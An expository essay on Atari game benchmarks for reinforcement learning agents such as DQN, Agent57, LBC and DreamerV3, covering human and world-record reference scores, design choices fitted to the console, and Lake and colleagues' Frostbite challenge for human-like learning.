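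The human scores used for comparison have also changed. In Beam Rider, the 2015 tester scored 5,775 and DQN 6,846, which gave DQN 120%. Most later papers use a list that puts the human score at 16,926.5, although they usually credit that list to DeepMind's 2015 test. Against that figure, DQN's score is about 39%. *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) uses a third list, with 14,961 for Beam Rider and 27.9 for Breakout, where the more common figure is 30.5. DQN counted as human-level in Beam Rider in 2015, but it would not have under either later list.

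### World records as the bar

Toromanoff and colleagues at MINES ParisTech and the car-parts company Valeo argued that nobody should use the tester's scores to call an agent superhuman. They pointed out that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had played Lee Sedol, a world champion. They proposed comparing Atari agents with human world records, which they collected from Twin Galaxies, a website that keeps video game records. The site had one for 58 of the 61 games they used.

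On the scale where the human tester scores 100%, the median world record was about 4,400%, while Rainbow, one of the strongest agents of the time, had a median of about 200%. The record in Breakout is 864 points, and the tester scored 30.5. In Montezuma's Revenge the record is 1,219,200 and the tester scored 4,753, so an agent could match the tester by scoring 0.4% of the record.

They then replaced the tester's score with the record in the formula and trained agents under stricter conditions. The agent was no longer told when it had lost a life, and it had to choose from all 18 actions in every game. The software also sometimes repeated the agent's previous action instead of taking the new one, which stops an agent from memorising a fixed sequence of moves. Rainbow's median against the records was 4.2% with its original training and 2.6% under the new rules. The group's improved version,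 Rainbow-IQN, reached 3.1% when it could play without a time limit, and it passed the record in four games. A median of 3.1% means that in half of the games its gain over random play was at most about 3% of the difference between random play and the best human score.

Removing the time limit was important to the argument because people set many records over several hours of play. It also showed that some scores depended mostly on how long the researchers let the agent play. In Atlantis, for example, a good agent never dies, and several agents had almost identical scores because they had all reached the 30-minute limit. Rainbow-IQN was still playing Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids after 100 hours, and those games account for three of its four records.

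Toromanoff and colleagues also described how the agents fell short. Because training counts every gain in score as 1, whatever its size, the agent in Bowling learned to avoid strikes and knock the pins down a few at a time. In Kangaroo it collected easy points on the first level and never tried to reach the next. In Bank Heist it found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level and spent the whole game collecting it. Each agent had found a way of scoring that beat similar ones, and small random changes to its play did not lead it to a better one.

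World records are also an imperfect benchmark. A record is the best result anyone has submitted, while an agent's score is usually an average over many games. Some records are also as high as the game allows. *Interpretable experiential learning based on state history and global feedback* (2026) notes that Breakout ends at 864 points, so an agent can equal that record but never beat it. The Seaquest record of 999,999 is probably the limit of the score display. In Asterix, the emulator resets the score to zero when it reaches a million, and Toromanoff and colleagues found that an almost perfect agent's reported scores varied randomly below that figure.

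### Does the reference have to be a good player?

Researchers who still use the tester's scores seldom defend them at length, but they have a reasonable case. Badia and colleagues accept that the scores may understate what people can do, but still treat them as a mark of "reasonable performance" across the games. The scores distinguish an agent that has learned to play a game from one that has barely begun to learn, which is what matters most in Montezuma's Revenge. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) uses them even more modestly, as fixed numbers that put different games on one scale.

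Normalised scores work for comparing two agents on one game, because the agent with the higher raw score also has the higher normalised score, whatever the reference. They work less well for averages over many games, because the reference decides how much each game counts. In the 2015 figures, 1,041 extra points in Video Pinball add as much to the mean as 20,114 extra points in Seaquest, because the tester was barely better than random play at pinball. A different tester could change the order of two agents with similar averages. The scores are also consistent only if everyone uses the same list of reference scores, and Beam Rider is an example where they do not.

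Which human score to compare against therefore depends on the claim. Comparison with the tester is enough to show that one program learned to play many games to a useful standard, which was the more important claim for a generic learner, but not that a program plays better than people can. On Breakout, the 2015 DQN beat random play by 13 times as much as the tester did, but by a little under half as much as the record score did.

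### Agent57 and what came after

Scores relative to the human tester rose quickly in the easier games and very slowly in the hardest. By 2019 two DeepMind agents were far ahead of DQN. MuZero, which learns a model of the game and plans with it, outscored the tester on 51 of the 57 games in the standard set. R2D2, a model-free descendant of DQN with a memory, did so on 52. In the remaining games they often learned nothing.

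Badia and colleagues, also at DeepMind, built Agent57 for those remaining games. It starts from an earlier agent called Never Give Up, which adds a bonus for novelty to the game's own reward:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

The bonus is high when a situation differs from those the agent has already met in the current game, and it fades as the situation becomes familiar over the course of training. In Montezuma's Revenge, it rewards the agent for going down the ladder long before the agent has found the key. The number β sets how much novelty counts, and the agent learns 32 policies at once, some that strongly favor novelty and others that pursue almost only points.

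Never Give Up gave every policy the same amount of play, whether or not that policy was helping. Agent57 adds a controller that picks one policy at the start of each game. It favours those that have scored well recently but still tries the others, so a game like Montezuma's Revenge can get more exploration than Pong. Each policy also has its own discount, from 0.99 up to 0.9999 per decision. At 0.9999, a reward half a minute away keeps about 96% of its value, compared with 1% in DQN, which helps in games with delayed rewards, such as Skiing. Badia and colleagues also used separate networks to estimate the value of points and the value of novelty, because a single network often became unstable when it had to learn both. Training the network's memory on sequences twice as long improved its play in Solaris, where rewards are also delayed.

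Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to outscore the tester on all 57 games, including some at which DQN had failed completely. This was a large step for the generic approach, but the result needs some qualification. Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to beat the tester on every game, according to *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a successor, MEME, that did the same in 390 million. *Learnable Behavior Control* (Fan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) points out that Agent57's published scores were the highest it had reached at any point in training. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the agent as "highly tailored for Atari".

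Agents still fell far short of the world records. Fan had already argued, in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021), that agents were far from superhuman, and had completed the list of records for all 57 games. LBC, the 2023 agent from Fan and colleagues, mixes several policies into one and learns which mixtures work. It beat 24 of the records within a billion frames. Its mean score on the tester's scale was about 10,000%, but the records averaged more than ten times that.

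In the doctoral dissertation *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, Lin (2025) compared the leading agents on the record scale, capping each game at 200% so that a few extreme scores could not dominate. LBC had a mean of 76.7% and a median of 64.9%. Agent57's mean was almost the same, at 76.3%, but its median was only 43.6%, so its average depended more on its best games. No agent in the comparison had a mean above 80%. Nobody appears to have published a newer agent's results against the full set of records, so LBC is probably still the best agent measured on this scale as of late 2026. Agents of this kind now play every game in the standard set better than DeepMind's tester did, but beat the best human scores in fewer than half.

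## How much of the learner was fitted to the games?

Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2015 that DQN had learned 49 games with "the same algorithm, network architecture and hyperparameters". This is accurate but incomplete. Only the number of outputs changed from game to game, and DeepMind used the same learning rate, discount, memory size and schedule of random moves for games as different as boxing, car racing and shooting down aliens.

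DeepMind also listed the knowledge it had built into the learner: that the input consists of images, that the game has a score, how many actions there are, and how many lives the player has left. The list omits several choices that suit Atari games in particular. Using the same setting in every game can also favour some games over others.

### A new network for every game

DeepMind trained DQN from scratch on each of the 49 games, for a total of a little over five years of play. Machado and colleagues point out that Space Invaders and Demon Attack are very similar, since in both the player controls a ship at the bottom of the screen and shoots at approaching enemies. A person who knew one would have a head start in the other, but DQN did not. By 2017, attempts to transfer learning between Atari games had covered only a dozen or so similar games, and most of these attempts needed a network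 that was already expert.

Separate training also let DeepMind choose which version of the network to report for each game. It tested each network at intervals during training and kept the version that scored best. Van Hasselt and colleagues, following the same procedure, tested after every million decisions and so had 50 versions to choose from. DeepMind measured the chosen version again in new games, so the published score was not simply the result of a lucky test. But the choice still relied on results from the game being tested, and it hid any later decline in performance.

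Machado and colleagues looked for such declines by training DQN five times on each of 60 games and averaging its scores over the last 100 episodes before each of four checkpoints. DQN scored highest at the final checkpoint, after 200 million frames, in only 35 of the 60 games. In Asterix, its average fell from 3,423 at 100 million frames to 2,867 at the end, and the five runs differed widely. They note that DeepMind's original results came from a single training run per game.

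### Flicker, lives and points

Some of DQN's design deals with peculiarities of a 1977 console, such as the flicker caused by drawing some objects only on alternate frames. Players hardly noticed it because the phosphors in televisions of the time faded slowly, so an object stayed visible during the frame that left it out. For a program that reads exact pixel values, the object is missing from that frame.

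In 2013 DeepMind had to treat one game differently. The agent looked at every fourth frame, and in Space Invaders the lasers blinked at a rate that made them invisible at that interval. Suppose a laser appears only on odd-numbered frames. An agent that looks at frames 2, 6, 10 and 14 will miss it every time, while one that looks at frames 2, 5, 8 and 11 will catch it half the time. DeepMind therefore used every third frame for Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues described this as the only difference in hyperparameters between the games. Yet in the same paper they also wrote that they had kept all hyperparameters constant, and concluded that the method had needed "no adjustment of the architecture or hyperparameters".

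The 2015 version removed the exception for Space Invaders by combining each frame with the one before it, since one of any two neighbouring frames contains the laser. DeepMind could then use every fourth frame in all 49 games. This was an improvement because nobody had to check in advance which games flickered. But the fix still depended on knowledge of how the Atari 2600 draws its pictures, and a robot with an ordinary camera would have no use for it. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018), a study of evolved Atari players, combined neighbouring frames in the same way but still used every third frame for Space Invaders, although the exception was no longer needed.

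The life counter was a more direct form of help. It let the program treat each lost life as the end of the game during training. DeepMind did not list it among the inputs in 2013. A human player can usually see the lives on the screen, but has to work out how much losing one matters. Machado and colleagues recommend using only the game-over signal, partly because the life counter is specific to each game and earlier work found that using it can make an agent play worse. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let their training games continue after a lost life so that their agents could learn strategies that span several lives.

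Clipping the rewards lets the same learning rate work for every game, but it also changes the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has time to hit either one target worth 100 points or two targets worth 10 points each. The single target gives the higher score, 100 against 20, but clipping makes each target worth 1 point in training, so the agent learns to prefer the pair. DeepMind tested the trained networks on the unmodified score, so in games like this it tested them on a different goal from the one it had trained them for. It acknowledged that clipping could affect performance.

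The Alberta group had earlier dealt with the same problem by dividing every reward by the size of the first one the agent received in that game. This keeps the proportions between rewards but assumes that the first is typical. Clipping is cruder, but it worked in most of DeepMind's games.

### Five games in both the tuning and the test

DeepMind chose its hyperparameters by what it called an informal search on Pong, Breakout, Seaquest, Space Invaders and Beam Rider, then used the same values on the other 44 games. This mostly followed the Alberta group's advice to tune on a few games and test on the rest. However, the main result, that DQN reached 75% of the human tester's level on 29 of 49 games, includes the five tuning games.

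Van Hasselt and colleagues reprint DeepMind's scores for every game, so the size of the effect is easy to check. Four of the five tuning games pass the 75% threshold, and Seaquest, at 26%, does not. Readers can also use the table to recalculate the result without Enduro and Q\*bert, which were not tuning games but which DeepMind had already worked on in 2013.

| Games counted | Number | At 75% or above | Share |
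| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All games | 49 | 29 | 59% |
| Tuning games only | 5 | 4 | 80% |
| Without the tuning games | 44 | 25 | 57% |
| Without any of the seven games from 2013 | 42 | 23 | 55% |

DQN passes on more than half of the games with or without the five used for tuning, though excluding those five lowers the median human-normalised score from 93.5% to 86%. Its high success rate on the tuning games is weak evidence that DeepMind fitted the design to them, since there is about a 31% chance that five games picked at random from the 49 would include at least four passes. DeepMind did not search systematically for the best settings because that would have taken too much computation, which limited how closely it could have fitted them to the five games.

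Leaving games out of the tuning protects against settings that suit only a few titles, but less so against settings that suit only the console. All 49 games have the same screen size, run at the same speed, use the same joystick and had to fit in the same small memory. A learning rate or replay memory size that works on five of them has a good chance of working on the others, but may not work on a different kind of task.

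Van Hasselt and colleagues argue that the games differ too much in appearance and rules for anyone to practically overfit them by tuning alone. That seems right for the large differences between DQN and earlier learners, but the team's own experiments show that tuning still matters a good deal. They first ran Double DQN with settings chosen for DQN. They then refreshed the target network every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000, cut the share of random moves, and slightly altered the last layer. On a test that started from positions in a human expert's games, these changes raised the median score from 88.4% to 116.7%. Replacing DQN with the untuned Double DQN had raised it from 47.5% to 88.4%, so the changes added about two-thirds as much as the new learning rule. However, fewer random moves during training seemed to make the agent worse at Tennis.

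### How long to hold the joystick

DeepMind held each action for four frames mainly to save computing time. Running the emulator for one frame takes much less computation than choosing a move with the network, so the agent can play about four times as many games in the same time. But this setting, usually called the frame skip, also affects what the agent can learn. It limits how quickly the agent can react and determines how far a run of random moves carries the player. It also changes how far ahead in game time the discount reaches, because 100 decisions last under seven seconds at four frames each but 100 seconds at 60 frames each.

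In *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of frame skipping on six of DeepMind's seven original games. They evolved small networks that received the positions of objects, using skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames, with five runs for each combination of game and skip. The best skip varied greatly between games. The networks did best with a skip of 180 frames in Seaquest, or one decision every three seconds, and with 60 in Space Invaders and Beam Rider. In Pong and Breakout they did best with no skipping, because those games need precise paddle movements. A skip of 180 always produced a score of zero in Breakout.

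Braylan and colleagues report that a long skip gave their networks the best results to date in Space Invaders and Q\*bert. However, they compared their networks' highest score in a single game with DQN's average, which favours their networks. In Q\*bert their networks reached 3,380, above DQN's 2013 average of 1,952 but below its best game of 4,500. In Space Invaders their 1,912 does beat DQN's best of 1,075. The comparison between skips is more reliable, because nothing else about the learner changed.

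They suggest that an agent with a long skip has fewer situations to learn about and can more easily connect an action with a much later result. Long actions also take random exploration further from the starting point. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, examined the trade-off mathematically. An agent that must repeat its actions cannot use some good strategies, but it makes fewer decisions before the task ends, and the gain in learning can outweigh the loss.

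How much the frame skip matters depends on the learner. The networks in *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) took the console's memory as input instead of the screen. In Seaquest, one of them scored 2,064 with a skip of 8 and 2,093 with a skip of 30, so the setting hardly mattered within that range. In Breakout, a skip of 8 gave slightly lower scores than the usual 4, and 30 was unsuitable. DeepMind's choice of four frames was therefore a reasonable compromise, though probably better for paddle games than for Seaquest. A generic learner might be expected to find a good setting itself. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) changes DQN so that the agent learns how long to hold each action.

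### Could the networks have memorised the games?

The evolved networks in Texas that received only noise had scored well by finding fixed sequences of moves, so DQN's high scores might also have come from memorising sequences. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*, explain how the original programmers kept the games from repeating exactly for human players. Many games produced "random" numbers from a formula that had a fixed starting value and advanced once per frame, even during the title screen. People got different games because they pressed the start button after different delays, but a program that starts at the same moment every time gets the same game.

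To measure how fragile memorised play is, they compared two evolved players on 61 games. One had trained on games that never varied, and the other with a 0.5% chance of a random action at each step. The memorising player scored higher when nothing varied, but its results dropped drastically when 0.5% of actions were random. Occasionally repeating the player's last action hurt the memorising player just as much and barely affected the other, so they recommended it for telling the two apart.

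Machado and colleagues added "sticky actions" to the Arcade Learning Environment. On every frame, the emulator has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The delay is usually short. If the agent keeps choosing the same new action, the chance that the emulator has not carried it out after four frames is about 0.4%. But small, unpredictable delays are enough to ruin a long sequence that depends on exact timing.

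They tested the method on a program they named the Brute. It records every sequence of moves it has tried, follows the best one so far and occasionally tries something different, all without interpreting the screen. In an earlier test, it had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames, without and with sticky actions, for the Brute, DQN and a linear learner with hand-designed features.

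| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky | Linear learner | Linear learner, sticky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 | 4,173 | 3,411 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 | 2,098 | 1,851 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 | 32.1 | 31.8 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 | 1,340 | 1,204 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 | 723 | 583 |

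Without sticky actions, the Brute had the highest score in Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute lost about 90% or more of its points in both games, while DQN's scores hardly changed. Machado and colleagues compared their results on 60 games with earlier ones and found lower scores for DQN and the linear learner only in Breakout, Gopher and Pong.

DeepMind had already taken precautions against memorised play. In 2015 it began each test game with a random number of idle moves, up to 30, to vary the starting position. This is weak protection, since a program like the Brute can still do well and the idle moves have no effect in Freeway. Making 5% of the network's moves random during testing was a better precaution. At 15 decisions a second, that is about one random move every 1.3 seconds. Mnih and colleagues argued in 2013 that an agent tested this way has to cope with many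 different situations. Hausknecht and Stone found that random moves at a tenth of that rate were enough to disrupt a memorising player. Together, this is strong evidence that DQN reacted to the screen rather than replaying a fixed sequence.

An agent that reacts to the screen may still depend on familiar situations. When DQN was tested from human starting positions, its median score was about half of the 93.5% it reached from the normal start. Its score fell from 6,012 to 125 on Asterix and from 4,977 to 831 on Zaxxon. The starting positions may not explain all of the drop, because the games from human starts also lasted up to 30 minutes instead of five, and their DQN results came from a separate study. Double DQN's median fell much less, from 114.7% to 88.4%. Van Hasselt and colleagues took this as a sign that the better learning rule had found more general solutions.

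### How much did the deep network add?

The linear learner in the table uses the hand-designed features of Liang, Machado and others. Their program treats each connected patch of one colour as an object. It records where the objects are and the distances between pairs of them, both at the current moment and compared with a moment earlier.

Liang and colleagues wanted to know which parts of DQN's success came from assumptions built into its design, such as reusing filters across the screen and stacking four images. They put similar assumptions by hand into the features of a linear learner. Machado and colleagues compared the two on 60 games with sticky actions and found that each did better in the same number of games. DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of the games after 10 million frames and needed about 100 million to catch up. The linear learner also improved more steadily, reaching its highest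 score at the last checkpoint in 50 games.

This weakens the claim that high scores depended on learning from pixels, but DQN is still no less generic than its rival. The hand-designed features work because Atari games draw objects as solid patches of colour, and they would be of little use on photographs. DQN's layers had to learn to detect objects, and the same kind of network also works on photographs. Machado and colleagues still judged DQN and its descendants the best methods overall, but found their advantage much smaller than the one deep networks had brought to image recognition. They added, citing experiments on other control tasks, that this advantage often required extra tuning.

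### One configuration beyond Atari

The best evidence that a single configuration can work far outside one family of games came a decade later. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) introduced DreamerV3, a model-based agent that learns to predict the results of its actions and practises on its own predictions. The researchers ran it with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, three-dimensional mazes and the building game Minecraft. It outscored methods specialised for the separate domains, and in Minecraft it learned to collect diamonds without human examples.

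DreamerV3 needed another way to handle rewards of very different sizes. Where DQN clips them, DreamerV3's networks learn to predict a compressed version:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the sign keeps negative rewards negative. A reward of 1 becomes 0.69, a reward of 100 becomes 4.6 and a reward of 10,000 becomes 9.2. The program converts the predictions back afterwards, so a large reward still counts for more than a small one and the agent pursues the real score. It also rescales large totals to a common range, so one exploration setting works for tasks with very different rewards.

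Hafner and colleagues observed that most reinforcement learning methods work readily on tasks like those their designers had in mind, but that moving them to a new domain takes expertise and experiment. A test on 49 games for one console could not detect this problem. DreamerV3 goes a long way towards solving it, but the researchers still trained a new agent for each task. They also still decided how long an action should last in each group of tasks, with four frames in Atari and one in Minecraft.

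## Why did Frostbite become a challenge problem for human-like learning?

DreamerV3 began each task with no experience of the others, as DQN had ten years earlier. Lake and colleagues had argued in 2016 that people never start from scratch like this, and that this is a large part of why they learn so much faster. They chose Frostbite, one of the 49 games in DeepMind's test, as a challenge problem. A machine that learns like a person should learn the game about as quickly as a person does, and should then be able to use what it has learned for other purposes. They published a revised version of their paper in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 2017, alongside 27 commentaries by other researchers, including one signed by 19 people at DeepMind.

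### How the game works

Activision published Frostbite for the Atari 2600 in 1983. The player controls Frostbite Bailey, who has to build an igloo beside an Arctic river before he freezes. Four rows of ice floes drift left or right across the water. According to the original instructions, reproduced on the website Everygamegoing, each jump onto a white floe adds a block to the igloo and turns the ice blue. Bailey can still stand on blue ice, but landing on it earns no points and adds no blocks. When all four rows are blue, they turn white again. When the igloo is complete, a door appears, and Bailey must get back to the shore and go in.

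The temperature starts at 45 degrees and falls steadily, and Bailey dies if it reaches zero before he enters the igloo. Snow geese, crabs and clams push him into the sea, which is fatal, and from the fourth level a polar bear chases him. Each fish he catches earns 200 points. A block is worth 10 points on the first level and 90 on the ninth, and entering the igloo always earns as much as 16 blocks. Bailey can also reverse the direction of a floe, but this removes a block from the igloo.

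A player has to plan beyond the next jump. If three rows are blue and the last white one is at the far side of the river, Bailey must cross the blue rows to reach it, timing each jump to land on ice, and still have time to return. A fish may be worth more points than the igloo on the first level, but chasing it with five degrees left could kill him. Lake and colleagues describe good play as a series of sub-goals, such as reaching a particular floe, each of which must leave the player in a safe position to pursue the next.

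The scoring helps a learner somewhat with this. Every white floe earns a few points, so the score rises with each step towards an igloo. Without those points, DQN would have to move at random until it happened to finish an igloo and enter it. A person can see the igloo growing and guess what it is for, with or without the points. In this respect Frostbite lies between Breakout, where points come all the time, and Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN never found any. But Farama Foundation's *Frostbite*, the reference entry for the game, lists all 18 joystick commands as possible actions, compared with four in Breakout, so a learner that starts with random moves has more actions to learn about.

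DQN learned only a little in Frostbite. It scored 6% on the human-normalised scale, a little over 300 points, while the human tester averaged 4,335. Entering the first two igloos earns 480 points, not counting points for the blocks, so DQN's average game can't have got far beyond the first igloo.

### 924 hours against two

Lake and colleagues cared less about DQN's low score than about how much practice it took to reach it. DeepMind trained DQN on 200 million frames (50 million decisions) of each game, which is about 926 hours at 60 frames a second (Lake and colleagues give 924). The human tester had practised for about two hours, so DQN had more than 460 times as much experience. Lake and colleagues acknowledge that the tester had probably played some of the games before, which would make the true ratio smaller.

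By 2016, other researchers had improved DQN considerably. One version replayed moments from its memory more selectively, and another combined this with a network that shared its weights more efficiently. In the preprint, Lake and colleagues credit these versions with 83% and 96% of the tester's score in Frostbite, but in the journal article they raise the second figure to 172%. The two articles also show learning curves for different programs. The percentages are shares of the tester's score, so random play gets about 1.5%, not 0%.

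| Article | Program | First hours | About 100 hours | About 200 hours | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint, 2016 | DQN with better replay | under 3.5% (2 hours) | 19% (116 hours) | 46% (231 hours) | 83% |
| Journal, 2017 | DQN with better replay and weight sharing | under 2% (5 hours) | 8% (100 hours) | 44% (200 hours) | 172% |

The difference between 96% and 172% probably comes from how the test games started. In the preprint, games started from positions in a human expert's play, which generally lowers the scores of DQN and its variants. The journal article gives a slightly different score for random play, which suggests that its games started from the normal position.

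By the higher figure, a direct descendant of DQN could already beat the tester by a wide margin, and later agents scored much higher still. Frostbite therefore could not show that this kind of learner was unable to play the game well. The argument had to rest on how slowly it learned and how little it could do with what it had learned. Even the better program of 2017 was still close to random play after five hours.

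Lake and colleagues compared these curves with their own play. Two of them, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, each watched about two minutes of expert play on YouTube and then played Frostbite in a browser emulator, in games of no more than five minutes. Ullman scored 3,520 after about 5 minutes of practice, 3,510 after 10 and 7,810 after 15. Tenenbaum scored 4,060 after about 5 minutes, 4,920 after 10 to 15, and 6,710 after no more than 20. Their first scores were 81% and 94% of the tester's average. Ullman's last score exceeded the best program's average after full training, which was 172% of the tester's.

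They called this an informal experiment. It had only two players, and both had a stake in the result. Both had also watched an expert play, which DQN had not. Their scores from single games were compared with the tester's average over 30 games, and Frostbite scores vary a lot from game to game, as Ullman's three show. The experiment can't show how quickly an ordinary person learns Frostbite, and controlled studies with more players came later. But none of these flaws seems likely to account for a gap between five minutes and several hundred hours.

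### Eleven other ways to play

The second half of the challenge, after learning speed, was to play Frostbite with a new goal. Lake and colleagues listed eleven, including getting the lowest possible score, coming as close as possible to 300 points without going over, staying alive for as long as possible, dying as quickly as possible, and collecting the most fish. They expected that a person who knew the game could manage any of these right away, while a DQN would need retraining for each.

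Frostbite became a challenge problem because it shows a limitation of Q-values, which combine in one number what a move leads to and how many points that is worth. Suppose Bailey is on a floe with white ice above him and a fish below, and the network values "up" at 5 and "down" at 3. If the aim changes to catching fish, "down" is the better move. The network can't work this out from the two values, because they don't separate the points that come from fish from the rest. A player with a model of the game knows where each move leads whatever the goal, so they can start planning for a new goal straight away. Lake and colleagues claim that this is the main advantage of model-based learning.

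A DQN can't reliably get the lowest score, or die quickly, by choosing the move with the lowest value, because each Q-value is calculated as if the best possible play will follow the move. The method would probably work at the edge of the ice, where one jump into the water is fatal. Where no single move is fatal, the move with the lowest value is the one that wastes the most time, and it may not bring Bailey any closer to the water.

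To stop near a target score, a player has to know how many points each action earns. On the first level, landing on ten white floes earns exactly 100 points, and a player aiming for that score must then avoid scoring again until the last life is gone. A DQN's value estimates don't help with this, because they discount later rewards and because DeepMind's training counted every gain as 1, whether it was a block worth 10 points or a fish worth 200.

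Some goals require a player to use the familiar rules differently. Someone who wants only to stay alive still has to build igloos, because the cold kills anyone who waits on the shore. Entering each igloo at the last possible moment requires judging how long it takes to get back to the door. A DQN would have learned to enter early instead, because its discount makes early points worth more. A player trying to get to the furthest level should ignore fish that are out of the way.

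The goal of touching every floe exactly once requires memory. The ice changes colour a row at a time, so the screen doesn't show which floes in a row Bailey has already used, and DQN's input covers only the last fifth of a second. Looking for hidden surprises depends on knowing that programmers like to hide them. Frostbite has one, a "magic fish" mentioned in the instructions, which appears near the score once a player has enough points.

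The remaining two goals involve another person. One is to beat a friend by a small margin to avoid embarrassing them, which requires estimating how well the friend will do and how they will feel about it. The other is to teach a friend to play efficiently, which requires being able to explain that white ice adds a block and blue ice doesn't. A list of values ranks the moves available at one moment but contains no reasons that a teacher could give.

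Lake and colleagues conjecture that a competent player could switch between these goals with little or no practice. This is plausible, but they did not test any of the goals on people or on DQN. They accept that a single neural network can learn several tasks and choose between them according to a stated goal, but point out that adding a new goal usually takes a lot more training. They also predict that changing the colour or appearance of the objects would ruin a trained DQN's play. They do not say how to score a machine on the eleven goals, so it is much harder to decide whether a program has passed this half of the challenge than whether it learns quickly.

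### What people bring to the game

Lake and colleagues suggest that a new player quickly gets a rough idea of the goal of Frostbite, the kinds of object in it, and what happens when they meet. The player makes mistakes, such as assuming that fish are dangerous, but soon corrects them. The player learns through small discoveries, such as finding that jumping on ice changes its colour, and then that changing its colour builds the igloo. Lake and colleagues propose several ingredients that make this learning possible.

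Intuitive physics is one kind of knowledge that people bring to Frostbite. From about two months old, infants expect objects to move along smooth paths, to hold together, and not to pass through each other or vanish. A player with these expectations sees floes, birds and fish from the first screen, whereas Lake and colleagues think that DQN probably doesn't divide the picture into lasting objects. They favour the idea that people predict events by running a rough mental simulation, much as a video game's software calculates how objects will fall and collide. In one experiment, such a simulation closely matched adults' guesses about whether towers of wooden blocks would fall over. PhysNet, a neural network from Facebook, did as well as people on pictures of real towers. However, it needed between 100,000 and 200,000 training scenes to answer that one question about towers of two to four blocks,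 while people can also say what would happen if someone glued two blocks together or bumped the table.

People also have intuitive psychology, the understanding that others have goals and beliefs, which is what makes two minutes of expert video so useful. If the expert keeps steering Bailey away from the birds, a viewer concludes that the expert thinks birds are dangerous, without having to die to find out. When a polar bear appears on a later level and follows Bailey around, an attentive player will avoid it at once.

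People also build causal models, which represent how events cause one another. In Frostbite, such a model would include the facts that stepping on a floe turns it blue and that a crab can push Bailey into the water. Lake and colleagues compare this model to the program that runs the game. Understanding the game means working backwards from the picture on the screen to the objects and events that produced it.

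Compositionality means building new ideas out of familiar parts. A later level of Frostbite may have more birds and differently spaced floes, but someone who knows what birds and floes do can handle the new arrangement without learning it separately. Convolutional networks have a limited form of this ability because they apply the same filters to every copy of an object. Lake and colleagues want learners to represent the objects and their relations explicitly.

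The last of Lake and colleagues' main ingredients is learning to learn, in which practice on some tasks speeds up learning on later ones. Anyone who has played a few video games knows that touching things usually has a good or bad effect, and that games have levels and lives. Researchers had tried to give deep networks a similar advantage. Actor-Mimic (2016) first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about four million frames (18.5 hours) of each. It could then reach some scores on new games in one or two million frames, while an untrained DQN needed four or five million. But one million frames is still more than four and a half hours of play, and Lake and colleagues say that, from what they have seen, people reach the same scores in a few minutes. They doubt that practice on many games would close the gap unless the learner also built causal models out of reusable parts.

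Lake and colleagues thought DQN's kind of learning had a place in human learning. Certain brain cells that release dopamine fire in proportion to the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got, and Q-learning uses a similar error to correct its estimates. People also seem to turn plans into habits with practice, and habits are faster but less flexible. Lake and colleagues objected that DQN learned only habits and could not plan.

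### Is the comparison fair?

One reviewer of an early draft objected that DQN and people are not doing the same task. A person starts Frostbite with knowledge from years of solving related problems, many of them video games, while DQN starts with none. Comparing the person's two hours of play with DQN's 924 therefore leaves out almost all of the human's training. Some researchers also count the millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain as training before birth.

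Lake and colleagues agreed with the reviewer and said this was another way of putting their own point. They wrote that "people never start completely from scratch" and called that the secret of people's success. Researchers who want machines to learn like people should give the machines the problem people face, which is how to use a large store of earlier knowledge on something new. An agent that begins every game from random weights does not face that problem.

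This answers the charge of unfairness, but if people's advantage comes from what they already know, the hours of play don't show that Q-learning is a worse learning rule than whatever the brain uses. A DQN with a person's background knowledge might learn Frostbite quickly too, and a person without it might learn very slowly. The comparison measures the learning rule and prior knowledge together, and separating their effects would require taking the knowledge away from people or giving it to machines.

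The strength of the reply also depends on the goal it assumes. Lake and colleagues said that their article had little bearing on researchers who wanted useful programs and did not care whether the programs worked like people. DeepMind could train on 38 days of play because the emulator runs far faster than the original console. Slow learning is a more serious problem where practice is difficult to get, as it is for a physical robot.

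### Build the knowledge in, or let the machine learn it?

Botvinick, Barrett and 17 DeepMind colleagues accepted most of this in *Building Machines that Learn and Think for Themselves* (2017). They included Kumaran and Hassabis, who had presented DQN to the public two years before. The group agreed that human-like intelligence needs rich internal models and prior knowledge, and that both help most when they capture very general features of the world. But they wanted agents to build their own models, with as little as possible designed by hand, and called this quality autonomy.

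Botvinick and colleagues mainly argued that building knowledge into a system by hand doesn't scale. Physics and psychology are mature sciences, so a designer can look up what to put into a model of falling blocks or of other people's goals. No such science exists for most things that people know about. Their examples were Japanese cuisine, ice skating and Frostbite itself. A person playing Frostbite may draw on knowledge of igloos, cold water, polar bears, levels, lives and points, and nobody is likely to write all that down for every game.

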